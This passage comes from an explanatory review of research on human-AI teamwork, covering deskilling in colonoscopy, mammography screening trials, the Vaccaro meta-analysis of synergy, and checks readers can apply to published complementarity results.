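| After 12 months | 0.70 | 72.0% | 85.0% | +1.0 |

A researcher who measured the team after one month would report five times as much synergy as one who measured it after a year, and after about 15 months there would be none.

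Augmentation, the team's gain over what the same person can now do without the AI, can grow even as the team gets worse. It rises from 6 points after one month to 13 after a year because the person's unaided accuracy falls faster than the team's. That makes the person's current unaided accuracy a poor baseline, and the accuracy of people who have never used the AI a better one.

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that distinguish these comparisons. The last column applies them to the example after 12 months, assuming that people who never get the AI stay at 84%.

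| Effect | Who is compared | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | People who have always had the AI, with people who never had it | +1.0 |
| Immediate | People using the AI for the first time, with people who never had it | 0.0 |
| Habituation | People who have always had the AI, with people using it for the first time | +1.0 |
| Skilling | People who have just lost the AI, with people who never had it | −12.0 |

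Most trials are designed to measure only the global effect, which is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, such a trial would show a gain of one point, but it would not show that the doctors would be 12 points less accurate than before if the program broke down.

Complacency affects the measurements differently from lost skill. A complacent person can still judge cases well but has stopped checking the advice, so her resolution rate falls but her unaided accuracy doesn't. Synergy disappears if she starts accepting every suggestion, or if she tires of false alarms and ignores the AI. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out why a benefit has faded, since the size of the effect alone doesn't explain it. A record of which suggestions people accepted would also help.

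### When the AI changes

When developers update a model, a user's good habit can become a bad one. Suppose a radiologist follows the AI except on images from an old scanner, which make up 10% of her cases. On those images she is right 80% of the time and the AI is right 40% of the time, so overruling it puts their combined accuracy 4 percentage points above the AI's alone. An update then raises the AI's accuracy on these images to 90%. If she keeps overruling it, their combined accuracy falls 1 point below the AI's, although she is as skilled as before.

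Real updates can improve an AI on some cases but not others, so users can't assume that a newer version is better everywhere. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a program that scores mammograms up to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. A radiologist who had learned how many of these cancers to expect among the lower scores would now find about half as many there. But for interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, the share with the top score stayed at about 45%.

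Experiments rarely include such a change. Wang and Baiocchi's framework assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. This makes the effects easier to define, but a program in regular use is likely to change.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Some of the most discussed evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. AI programs mark possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

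*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After its introduction, the AI was on some days and off others. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

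| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after the AI was introduced. A trial that started after that point would have covered only the last two rows and shown a gain of 2.9 points from the AI. Even with the AI on, the rate was 3.1 points lower than before the AI was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy may have exaggerated its benefit, because using AI may have lowered the doctors' performance in the unassisted examinations.

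The study can't establish that the AI caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, but adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. A more serious problem is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards.

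In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that this extra work may have tired the doctors or left them less time. Some of the additional examinations may have replaced screening ones, so the doctors' total workload may have grown by less than the number of additional examinations. But the suspension could also have changed which patients they saw, in ways that wouldn't show in the patients' age and sex.

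Detection rates fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean. That would explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the centres had joined the study because their rates were unusually high.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in a letter. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest, which they call skill reallocation. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The number of advanced adenomas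 found per examination did not change, which fits the idea that doctors were still finding the more dangerous growths, but these were too rare for a firm conclusion. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in Norway. Thirteen doctors did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

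| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group showed a statistically significant change between the first period and the last, so the study found no lost skill or lasting improvement, but it does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had an average of 17 months between the first period and the last, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss.

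The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once AI is removed. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after AI was introduced, and doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving. Over three years, however, doctors may improve for reasons unrelated to AI.

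These studies provide some evidence about unaided skill and augmentation, but not about complementarity. A detection program can't examine a bowel by itself, because it only analyzes images from the camera the doctor controls. Researchers could run it on recorded examinations, but its score would still depend on how well the doctor had moved the camera.

### Screening trials that compare workflows

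Researchers can measure complementarity in breast screening because a program can judge a mammogram without a radiologist, but large trials usually compare one workflow with another. The best example is MASAI, a Swedish trial. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how MASAI's AI sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this workflow with the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

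*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports the results of a trial with 105,934 women. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is strong evidence of augmentation for the workflow as a whole. But no group relied on the AI alone, so the trial does not show whether radiologists working with AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

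Researchers could still estimate the missing figure, because the program scored every mammogram in the AI group. They could choose the cut-off score that flags 1.5% of women without cancer, matching the radiologists' specificity, and count the cancers that score above it. The estimate would be too low if the AI had flagged cancers that radiologists dismissed and nobody has found since. ScreenTrustCAD, another study of mammography screening, makes this easier. Its AI acted as an independent third reader whose results the radiologists did not see, and any mammogram above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had selected it. Researchers can therefore compare the AI's verdicts with those of radiologists it had not influenced.

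MASAI tracked women after screening to count interval cancers, but following patients for a long time doesn't show whether the radiologists' use of the AI changed. An early analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting those cancers from the published final totals, and assuming equal groups, gives a rough estimate for the remaining women of about 7 per 1,000 with AI and just under 5 without. The radiologists may have become better at using the AI, but a change of this size could easily be due to chance, because even a trial with more than 100,000 women has too few cancers to show how the benefit develops over time.

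In a trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 74% without the language model GPT-4 and 76% with it. The model alone scored 92%, so the synergy was −16 points. But the doctors worked on written cases, and the result does not show how well they would use the model after months of practice.

### Building time into the design

Researchers who can run only one session should report synergy for each block of cases as well as the average. In the 30-case example, synergy is 0.5 points over the first ten cases, 1.3 over the next ten and 2.1 over the last ten. They need to randomize the order of the cases, or a run of easy ones at the end will look like learning.

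A short session also makes such trends hard to detect. If everyone learns at the rate in the example, a study needs about 750 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first and last ten cases. If each participant judges 300 cases, about 30 participants are enough to detect the difference between the first and last hundred. The longer study needs fewer than half as many judgements in total, but researchers should spread it over several days so that fatigue doesn't cancel out the learning. They would still need more than 30 participants to measure how much people differ.

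A second session some weeks later, with new cases, shows whether people still know when to overrule the AI. Participants should do part of this session without the AI, and people who have never used it should judge the same cases. The blood cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* lacked such a group, so its participants may have become more accurate because of practice or the earlier feedback instead of the AI. To find out whether participants have lost skill or are making less effort, researchers could offer a random half of them a large bonus for accuracy in the unaided test. If the bonus restores their earlier accuracy, they still have the skill but had stopped using it.

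For studies that last months, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Researchers divide the trial into periods and randomly assign people to always have the AI, never have it, or gain or lose it at the start of a later period. With five periods there are ten possible schedules, so the trial needs at least ten people. Comparing the schedules gives all four effects from the second period onwards, but each schedule has few people, which makes the estimates less precise. With a small staff, it may be better to compare only people who always have the AI with people who never do, and give up on measuring the other effects.

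Many trials instead switch the AI on and off at random from case to case. This makes good use of a few participants, but the unassisted cases then come from people who have recently used the AI, as they did in Poland. If that experience changes how people work, the trial gives a biased estimate of what full adoption would do. Wang and Baiocchi mention a field experiment that randomized advice to a judge deciding on pretrial release. The researchers tested whether advice in one case had affected later decisions and found no sign that it had, but they acknowledged that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

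Whichever design they choose, researchers can measure the AI's standalone accuracy in every period by running it silently on unassisted cases and recording what it would have recommended. In the wrist X-ray example, the hospital could assign 20 junior doctors to the ten schedules over five two-month periods and ask the supplier to keep version 4 throughout. If the supplier has to replace it, the hospital should report the results before and after the change separately, and run both versions on the same X-rays to see which of the doctors' habits still make sense.

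## How the choice of tasks sets the average result of the literature

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one average, so that average depends on the choices of everyone who designed the studies. The best-known average in this field comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each effect size, measured in Hedges' g, compares the team with a baseline in one condition of an experiment. Average synergy was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) and average augmentation was 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of about 9 points, as it did on the beer reviews, the average team would score about 2 points below the better partner and 6 points above people alone.

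Few experiments were close to this average. The estimated variance of the true synergies is 1.19, so their standard deviation is about 1.1. If they follow a bell curve, about 42% are positive. The share in the raw results is similar, with 140 of the 315 effect sizes for accuracy on decision tasks (44%) showing complementarity.

### Which experiments count

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases, found 5,126 papers and kept 74. To qualify, a paper had to report how well the human, the AI and the team each performed, with enough detail to calculate the standard deviations. This rule excludes studies of tasks that one partner can't do alone, such as colonoscopy, and trials such as MASAI that compare workflows without measuring the AI's performance by itself.

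In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled experiments with generative AI, such as language models and image generators, and no longer required a score for the AI alone. They collected 1,955 effect sizes but could calculate synergy for only 171 of them, from 54 experiments. Their earlier rule would have excluded the other 91%. They warn that experiments that score the AI alone may differ systematically from the rest. For instance, an AI is easy to score alone when it sorts images and harder to score alone when it contributes ideas to a person's work.

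The 2024 average is also weak evidence about workplaces, because Berger and colleagues found that all 370 effect sizes came from artificial laboratory or online settings rather than field experiments. It also doesn't fully reflect the uncertainty that comes from the choice of cases. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some studies used 500 images and others only 15, but they weighted results by how much scores varied between participants. Their weights therefore leave out the kind of uncertainty that came from using 15 photographs in the skin cancer study.

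### How the mix of tasks changes the average

The AI alone outperformed the human alone in 249 of the 370 effect sizes, and the human outperformed the AI in the other 121. Average synergy was −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) in the first group and +0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) in the second. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

(249 × −0.54 + 121 × 0.46) / 370 = −0.21

which is close to the published −0.23. The next table shows what happens to this average if the groups keep their results but their shares change.

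| Share of effect sizes where the AI is better | Average synergy |
|---|---|
| 80% | −0.34 |
| 67% (the actual share) | −0.21 |
| 50% | −0.04 |
| 46% | 0.00 |
| 30% | +0.16 |

This calculation is rough because it ignores the extra weight that a meta-analysis gives to more precise studies and counts conditions instead of tasks. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues, for example, supplied 36 effect sizes from three tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the two groups separately and found averages of −0.53 when the AI was better and +0.39 when the human was better. With those figures, the actual mix gives −0.23, and the average would be positive if the AI were better in fewer than 42% of effect sizes.

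With either set of figures, the literature would have reported complementarity on average if people had usually been the better partner, even if every team had behaved exactly as it did. The 67% resulted from separate decisions in 74 papers, most of them made for convenience or to suit a particular question. Brunswik's complaint about hand-picked cases also applies to tasks, because an average over tasks describes a wider set of tasks only if someone has sampled them from that set.

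### Why teams gain when the human is better

Synergy is measured against the better partner, so a wide accuracy gap makes it harder to achieve. The earlier examples showed that this is true whichever partner is ahead. The baseline alone could therefore explain the difference between the groups only if the gap was smaller where the human was better.

The gap between human and AI seems to have been larger where the human was better. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared the team with the AI alone, and subtracting that difference from augmentation (the team's gain over the human alone) gives an estimate of the gap. Where the AI was better, the team beat people by 0.74 standard deviations and trailed the AI by 0.53, so the AI led people by about 1.3. Where the human was better, the team beat people by 0.40 and the AI by 2.20, so people led the AI by about 1.8. These estimates are rough because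 the two comparisons use different standard deviations, and a few very weak AIs may have inflated the 1.8 figure.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that human judgement explains the difference. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. They hypothesize that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at deciding when to trust it. Thomas Malone, a co-author, gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis by contrasting the fake-review and bird tasks in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. This contrast is weak evidence, because the bird teams achieved complementarity only when they read descriptions of the AI's weaknesses.

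A simpler explanation is that people tend to keep their own answers, which works better when those answers are usually right. The stubborn participant from the first section, for example, had a synergy of −4 points when the AI was right in most disagreements and +2 when the human was right in most of them, with the same habits and no better judgement of the advice.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to record how often people keep their right answers and how often they keep their wrong ones. The difference between these rates should be larger where the human is the better partner if more accurate people judge advice better, but should stay the same if they are merely stubborn. The meta-analysis can't be used to test this because it contains only average scores.

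Chance also slightly lowers measured synergy when the partners are nearly equal. The baseline is the higher of their two measured scores, which tends to be too high because the leading partner may be ahead partly by luck. If the partners are truly equal and the AI's score is exact, this raises the baseline by about 0.09 standard deviations with 20 unaided participants and 0.04 with 100. That is too little to explain the difference between the groups.

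### What the subgroup averages can establish

Vaccaro and colleagues also report averages by type of AI, participant and task. The last column of the next table shows the AI's estimated lead over people, calculated by the same subtraction as before. A negative figure means people performed better.

| Group | Effect sizes | Synergy (95% confidence interval) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated AI | 65 | −0.15 (−0.64 to 0.35) | 0.27 |
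| Deep learning models | 198 | −0.02 (−0.27 to 0.24) | −0.01 |
| Simpler models | 107 | −0.59 (−0.85 to −0.33) | 0.90 |
| Crowdworkers | 164 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.31 |
| Other participants | 206 | −0.14 (−0.38 to 0.10) | 0.38 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.43 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | −0.55 |
| Published in 2020 | 68 | −0.56 (−0.90 to −0.21) | 0.85 |
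| Published in 2021 | 107 | −0.47 (−0.76 to −0.18) | 0.71 |
| Published in 2022 | 130 | +0.01 (−0.39 to 0.42) | −0.24 |
| Published in 2023 | 65 | +0.11 (−0.21 to 0.44) | 0.14 |

The groups with the largest losses are also those where the AI was furthest ahead. Some of this pattern arises because both columns depend on how the team compares with the AI. Even so, if the AI's lead also differs between two groups, a difference in their results is poor evidence that the kind of model or task matters.

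The result for simulated AI is compatible with a medium-sized loss, a smaller gain or no effect. Such a wide interval is unsurprising because experimenters can script the AI to have any accuracy. Researchers can't tell from this result whether scripting the advice raises or lowers synergy. To find out, they would have to compare scripted advice with a real model's advice at the same accuracy and on the same task.

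Crowdworkers had a larger average loss than other participants, but the difference of 0.15 has a rough confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.47. Experts and non-experts both averaged −0.23. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to pay less attention to participant type and other factors that made no significant difference. The interval for crowdworkers is too wide to support that advice, since it includes an advantage for other participants twice the size of the average loss. In their newer analysis, crowdworkers gained less from generative AI than other people did (p < 0.001), but that result is about augmentation, so it does not show which group comes closer to complementarity.

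Creation tasks, in which people write or design something, had better results than decision tasks, in which they choose an option or estimate a number. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but the gain on creation tasks might be, because it was estimated from only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues think the difference arises because creative work often includes routine parts, such as filling in the details of an image, which the AI can take over. But people were also better than the AI on the creation tasks and worse on the decision tasks, which could also explain the difference. In the newer analysis, people and AI performed about equally on creation tasks, while the AI was much better on decision tasks. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to test creation tasks on which the AI is better and decision tasks on which people are better.

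The rise in synergy over the years may reflect a change in tasks. The AI's lead over people fell from about 0.8 standard deviations in the first two years to roughly zero in the last two, while augmentation hardly changed between 2020 and 2022 and was only somewhat higher in 2023. AI models were improving throughout, so researchers had probably moved to tasks on which people could keep up. Bansal and colleagues had argued in 2021 for pairing people with an AI that performs about as well as they do, and others may have followed their example. Vaccaro and colleagues cautiously suggest another explanation, that researchers have become better at designing studies that produce synergy.

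### Tasks that researchers tend to pick

Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks, ways of working and participants in their data may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. They call this a possible research topic selection bias and distinguish it from publication bias, which arises when journals favour studies with positive results. They found no sign of publication bias in the synergy results, but their tests only detect differences between small and large studies. A bias towards certain tasks would not show up in those tests if it were present in studies of all sizes.

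Nature Human Behaviour published the reviews and replies with the paper, as *Peer Review Information*, and they show that this problem came up before publication. The first version covered only 25 papers, plus new experiments in which people wrote web-page code with the language model GPT-3. One reviewer argued that either the human or the AI usually dominates a task, so working together is unlikely to improve average performance, and that studies tend to focus on tasks the AI does well. On this view, a negative average is to be expected and does not mean that people should stop working with AI. People may still be needed to catch rare but disastrous errors, which average accuracy hardly reflects.

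The authors replied by listing five papers that had found synergy. The first was an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues had deliberately matched the partners. The list shows that synergy can occur, but it doesn't answer the point about selection. The authors also added a discussion of rare errors and expanded the review to 74 papers.

Another reviewer objected that combining the results hid important information and asked for separate figures for cases where the human was better and cases where the AI was better. In response, the authors added the table that gives the averages of −0.53 and +0.39. A third reviewer observed that much of the gain over people alone might come from a strong AI helping weak performers, as search engines and word processors also do. The authors had called this gain "weak synergy" and renamed it "augmentation".

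### How the results age

The review file also shows how quickly a result can become outdated. In the GPT-3 experiments, people working with the model had coded better than the model alone. By the first reviews, in May 2023, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and the reviewer who raised the selection problem suspected that this advantage had already disappeared. The authors removed these experiments for other reasons, but the published average includes many results that depend just as much on the models of their time.

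In a 2022 experiment by Vivian Lai and co-authors, people edited summaries written by an AI. People alone scored 5.8 out of 7, the AI alone 4.7 and the team 5.5. A better language model could outscore people, which would move the task into the group where the AI is ahead. A stronger model would also put the AI ahead in the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where it matched people.

Suppose newer models now outperform people in half of the 121 effect sizes where people used to be better. If average synergy stays the same both where people are better and where the AI is better, the rough estimate of overall synergy falls from −0.21 to −0.38. The true figure could be lower, because the AI's lead would also grow on tasks where it was already ahead. It could be higher if people deferred more often to a model they knew to be better, since always following the AI gives a synergy of zero.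 We can't tell from the published average for 2020–2023 which would happen.

Researchers still apply that average to newer systems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), for example, cites it in discussing whether people and AI systems that do scientific research could achieve more together than separately. The experiments behind the average covered tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices, and the latest appeared in June 2023. The same paper mentions that collaboration worked better when people initially outperformed the AI. This finding is a better guide to a new system than the overall average, because anyone who has measured how well the system and its users perform separately can apply it. But it comes from comparing different tasks, so its prediction for a new system still needs to be tested.

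The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is the best check on whether the older pattern persists. It excludes simulated AI and shares almost no studies with the first analysis.

| | Published 2020–2023 | Generative AI, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

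The pattern is the same in both analyses, and the difference in synergy between them could easily be due to chance. Excluding eight outlying experiments changes the newer average from −0.35 to −0.20. Even a real fall in synergy would not show that people work less well with generative AI, because a different mix of studies could produce the same result. With the group averages from 2024, a set of studies in which the AI was better 81% of the time would also give −0.35.

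In the newer analysis, synergy was higher when people and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task (p = 0.031). The older analysis had only four effect sizes for divided work, with an average of 0.22 (interval −0.42 to 0.87). AI explanations were associated with greater augmentation in the newer studies but made no clear difference in the older ones. Berger and colleagues found that the value of explanations in those older studies seemed to depend on outcome feedback. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new subgroup results as exploratory because they did not correct for testing many factors and the studies differ in several ways at once.

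AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data, so the analysis can include new studies as they appear. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and call this a sanity check. A second agent, built on a different family of models, agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% about full papers. The second agent also found no wrong numbers in the data from another 30 papers. But two AI models can make the same mistake, so larger independent checks are still needed.

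Even with faster updating, a model may be outdated by the time experiments with it can be included, because the new analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers. The journal was still requesting final changes to the first analysis in August 2024, 14 months after the last study in it had appeared. An average published in 2026 can therefore cover generative AI but not the strongest models of that year.

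## Checking whether a reported result would survive other choices

Ferrario and colleagues define complementarity relative to a task, a data set and a fixed way of working together. A published gain was therefore measured on the cases in that study, and readers interested in other cases have to work out whether it would hold for them. Six checks can help. Some need only the paper, while others need data that the researchers may have to supply.

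### Six checks in order

A reader can first compare the AI's accuracy on all the cases the researchers had with its accuracy on the cases participants saw. A paper that gives only one of these, or only the round number that participants read, is a warning sign. If either accuracy is missing, the reader can ask for the AI's answer to every case in the pool.

It is reassuring when an AI is about as accurate on a test sample as on the full cohort, but the gap between the AI and people may still differ. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* used a sample of 250 brain scans, chosen so that the program's sensitivity and specificity stayed close to its results for the whole cohort. But 130 of the scans showed strokes that the researchers expected people to find hard to see. The program performed as usual while the readers probably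 did worse than usual, so the accuracy gap between them may have changed.

The next thing to check is how the researchers picked the cases and whether they had seen pilot results when they did so. Words like "curated" or "carefully selected" with no rule behind them are a reason for caution. To judge the selection, a reader needs the rule, the size of the pool, the number of cases dropped at each step and the pilot scores. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* has a rule that others could repeat. It included all 129 eligible malignant lesions from a fixed period and 129 benign ones drawn at random.

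That rule makes half the cases malignant, so the next check is to recompute synergy for the case mix in deployment. An even split between positive and negative cases is the most common sign that a study's mix may differ from the one in deployment. If the paper gives only overall scores, the reader will need to request the accuracy of the human, the AI and the team on positive and negative cases separately.

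Readers can also check whether the statistics allow for other cases as well as other people. A test's degrees of freedom, printed beside the result, are roughly the number of independent observations behind it. If a study has 20 cases but its tests have hundreds of degrees of freedom, the researchers have probably treated every answer as independent. Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem with the pictures and words they show people. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* found much smaller standardized effects after treating these stimuli as a sample, and attributed the drop to the small number of stimuli in each experiment.

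*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that cases need not be a random sample, as long as the researcher could have chosen others. This is a good reason to include the uncertainty from the choice of cases even when they were hand-picked, although no interval can correct for hand-picking. To run this check themselves, readers need a file with one row per answer, labeled by participant and case.

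It also helps to check the instructions participants received. The stated accuracy may differ from the accuracy they experienced, and the paper may not say whether they learned the right answers. The exact wording and the timing of any feedback are worth requesting. In the breast ultrasound study, the researchers told readers that about half the lesions were malignant. This kept readers from assuming the much lower share they see at work, but the result therefore describes readers who expect about half the lesions to be cancer.

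Finally, readers can compare early and late trials by requesting synergy by block and the position of each case in each participant's session. A single average for the whole session is a warning sign because it would not show a difference between early and late trials.

When researchers can't supply the data, the check remains open. A result with several open checks supports only a possibility claim.

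### A gain among professional annotators

*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) reports complementarity under conditions much closer to real work than those in most experiments. The 78 participants were professional data annotators who drew boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur them. The task leaves little room for error, because a face missed in a single frame can reveal who someone is.

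The researchers divided the annotators into three groups of 26 and gave every group the same 24 first-person videos, each 30 seconds long. One group worked without AI, and the other two corrected boxes that an AI had drawn. The "restrained" AI kept only detections with a confidence of at least 0.8. The "zealous" AI used the same face detector but kept anything above 0.01, then removed duplicates and faces that appeared for fewer than ten frames in a row.

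Xu and colleagues measured quality with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of drawn boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real faces that have a correct box).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a video contains 1,000 faces, counting each frame separately. An AI that finds 800 of them and draws no wrong boxes has a precision of 100%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 88.9%. An AI that finds all 1,000 but adds 250 wrong boxes has the same F1 but leaves an annotator with different work. Deleting a wrong box throughout a video takes two clicks, whereas adding a missed face can mean adjusting a box over many frames. Xu and colleagues therefore expected the zealous AI, which misses fewer faces but draws more wrong boxes, to be the better partner.

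| | AI alone (F1) | Annotators (F1) | Synergy | Hours per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 94.5% | | 1.05 |
| Restrained AI | 93.4% | 96.9% | +2.4 | 0.91 |
| Zealous AI | 90.9% | 96.8% | +2.3 | 0.73 |

Both AIs scored below the unaided annotators, so synergy here is the gain over people alone. The zealous AI saved more time than the other, although its initial boxes had a lower F1.

The AIs' accuracy on all cases cannot be checked. The videos came from Ego4D, a large public collection, and nobody had marked the correct faces in them. Even for the videos in the study, the researchers had no correct answers until the annotators finished. Estimating the AIs' usual F1 would require annotating a random sample of similar videos.

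**The choice of cases partly passes.** The researchers had no right answers to score the AIs against, so they couldn't have picked videos on which the AIs had a convenient F1. They ran two pilot studies with ten annotators each, but these used a separate video of a shopping scene and served to improve the AI and the design of the experiment. However, the researchers selected the study's videos by hand to balance difficulty and variety, and they give no rule that someone else could use to select a comparable set.

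Xu and colleagues' paper doesn't show whether the gain in F1 would hold for a different mix of videos in deployment. It classes videos as easy, medium or hard, with about one, two, or at least three faces on screen, but reports F1 only for all of them together. It does report times for each class, and neither AI saved a measurable amount of time on easy videos, so a company whose videos mostly show one person should not expect the average time saving.

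The analysis fails the check on resampling cases and people because it treats 1,842 submissions as independent, although they came from 77 people (after the researchers excluded one annotator) and 24 videos. The comparison between the two AIs should use 48 scores, one for each AI on each video, but the test has 854 degrees of freedom, which would require at least 856 scores. The researchers seem to have counted the same AI output once for every annotator who received it.

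The 2.4-point gain may still be real. With 25 unaided annotators and 26 in the restrained group, it is significant at the 5% level if annotators' average scores have a standard deviation below about 4.3 points. If the videos are treated as the sample instead, it is significant if the standard deviation of the gain across videos is below about 5.7 points. Both conditions are plausible, because the published test implies that single submissions varied by roughly 8 points, and averages over many submissions should vary less. Confirming them would require the individual scores.

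The study passes the check on **instructions and feedback**. The annotators knew that they were testing new AI assistance, and Xu and colleagues don't mention giving them a false accuracy figure. Nobody could have given them outcome feedback because the right answers did not exist yet, which is also true for annotators at work.

We cannot check whether the result differs between early and late trials, because the paper gives only averages for the whole period. The design is well suited to this comparison, since each annotator worked through the videos in random order over two to three weeks.

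Xu and colleagues also had all three groups annotate another 12 videos without AI. Annotators who had used the restrained AI were slower than those who had never had an AI, mainly because of the novices among them. Those who had used the zealous AI were about as fast as the group that had never had one. These comparisons provide an estimate of what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, which few studies do, but they don't show whether synergy rose or fell while the AI was in use.

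The answers used for scoring may also favor the AI. The researchers built them by combining equal numbers of manual and AI-assisted submissions from participants, then had an expert refine the result. If the AI drew a box slightly off or missed a small face and annotators didn't correct it, the consensus could contain the same error. The AIs and the teams would then score too high, and the unaided annotators too low. The synergy was only 2.4 points, so even a small bias would matter. A new set of answers from outside annotators working without AI could settle whether this bias exists.

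Excluding the annotator biases the result the other way. This person was in the unaided group and had repeatedly submitted bad work, so the exclusion raised the human baseline and made complementarity harder to show. Xu and colleagues concede that they might not have noticed equally careless people in the other groups, because the AI had already drawn decent boxes for them.

### One protocol, four tasks

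Even a study that passed every check would describe only its own task. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021) released data that show how much the choice of task can matter. Each crowdworker answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four tasks: naming the period of a painting, recognizing a city from a photograph, spotting sarcasm in online comments, or guessing from census data whether someone earned at least $50,000. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider and could then move their mark. They got no feedback, and in the main experiments the researchers told everyone that the advice was 80% accurate.

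Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, reanalysed 34,783 of these predictions from 1,088 people. The table's last column shows how much advice reduced the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the participant's stated probability and the truth). The other columns come from the original US experiments and cover advice labelled as coming from AI.

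| Task | People before advice | Advice alone | People after advice | Synergy | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 65.7% | 76.6% | 77.5% | +0.9 | 0.058 |
| Cities | 72.5% | 80.5% | 78.7% | −1.8 | 0.034 |
| Sarcasm | 73.1% | 78.9% | 76.4% | −2.5 | 0.037 |
| Census | 70.5% | 73.4% | 74.0% | +0.6 | 0.014 |

The reduction in error, a measure of augmentation, is about four times as large on art as on census data, even though the procedure and the kind of advice were the same. A researcher who ran only the art task would have judged the advice far more useful than one who ran only the census task.

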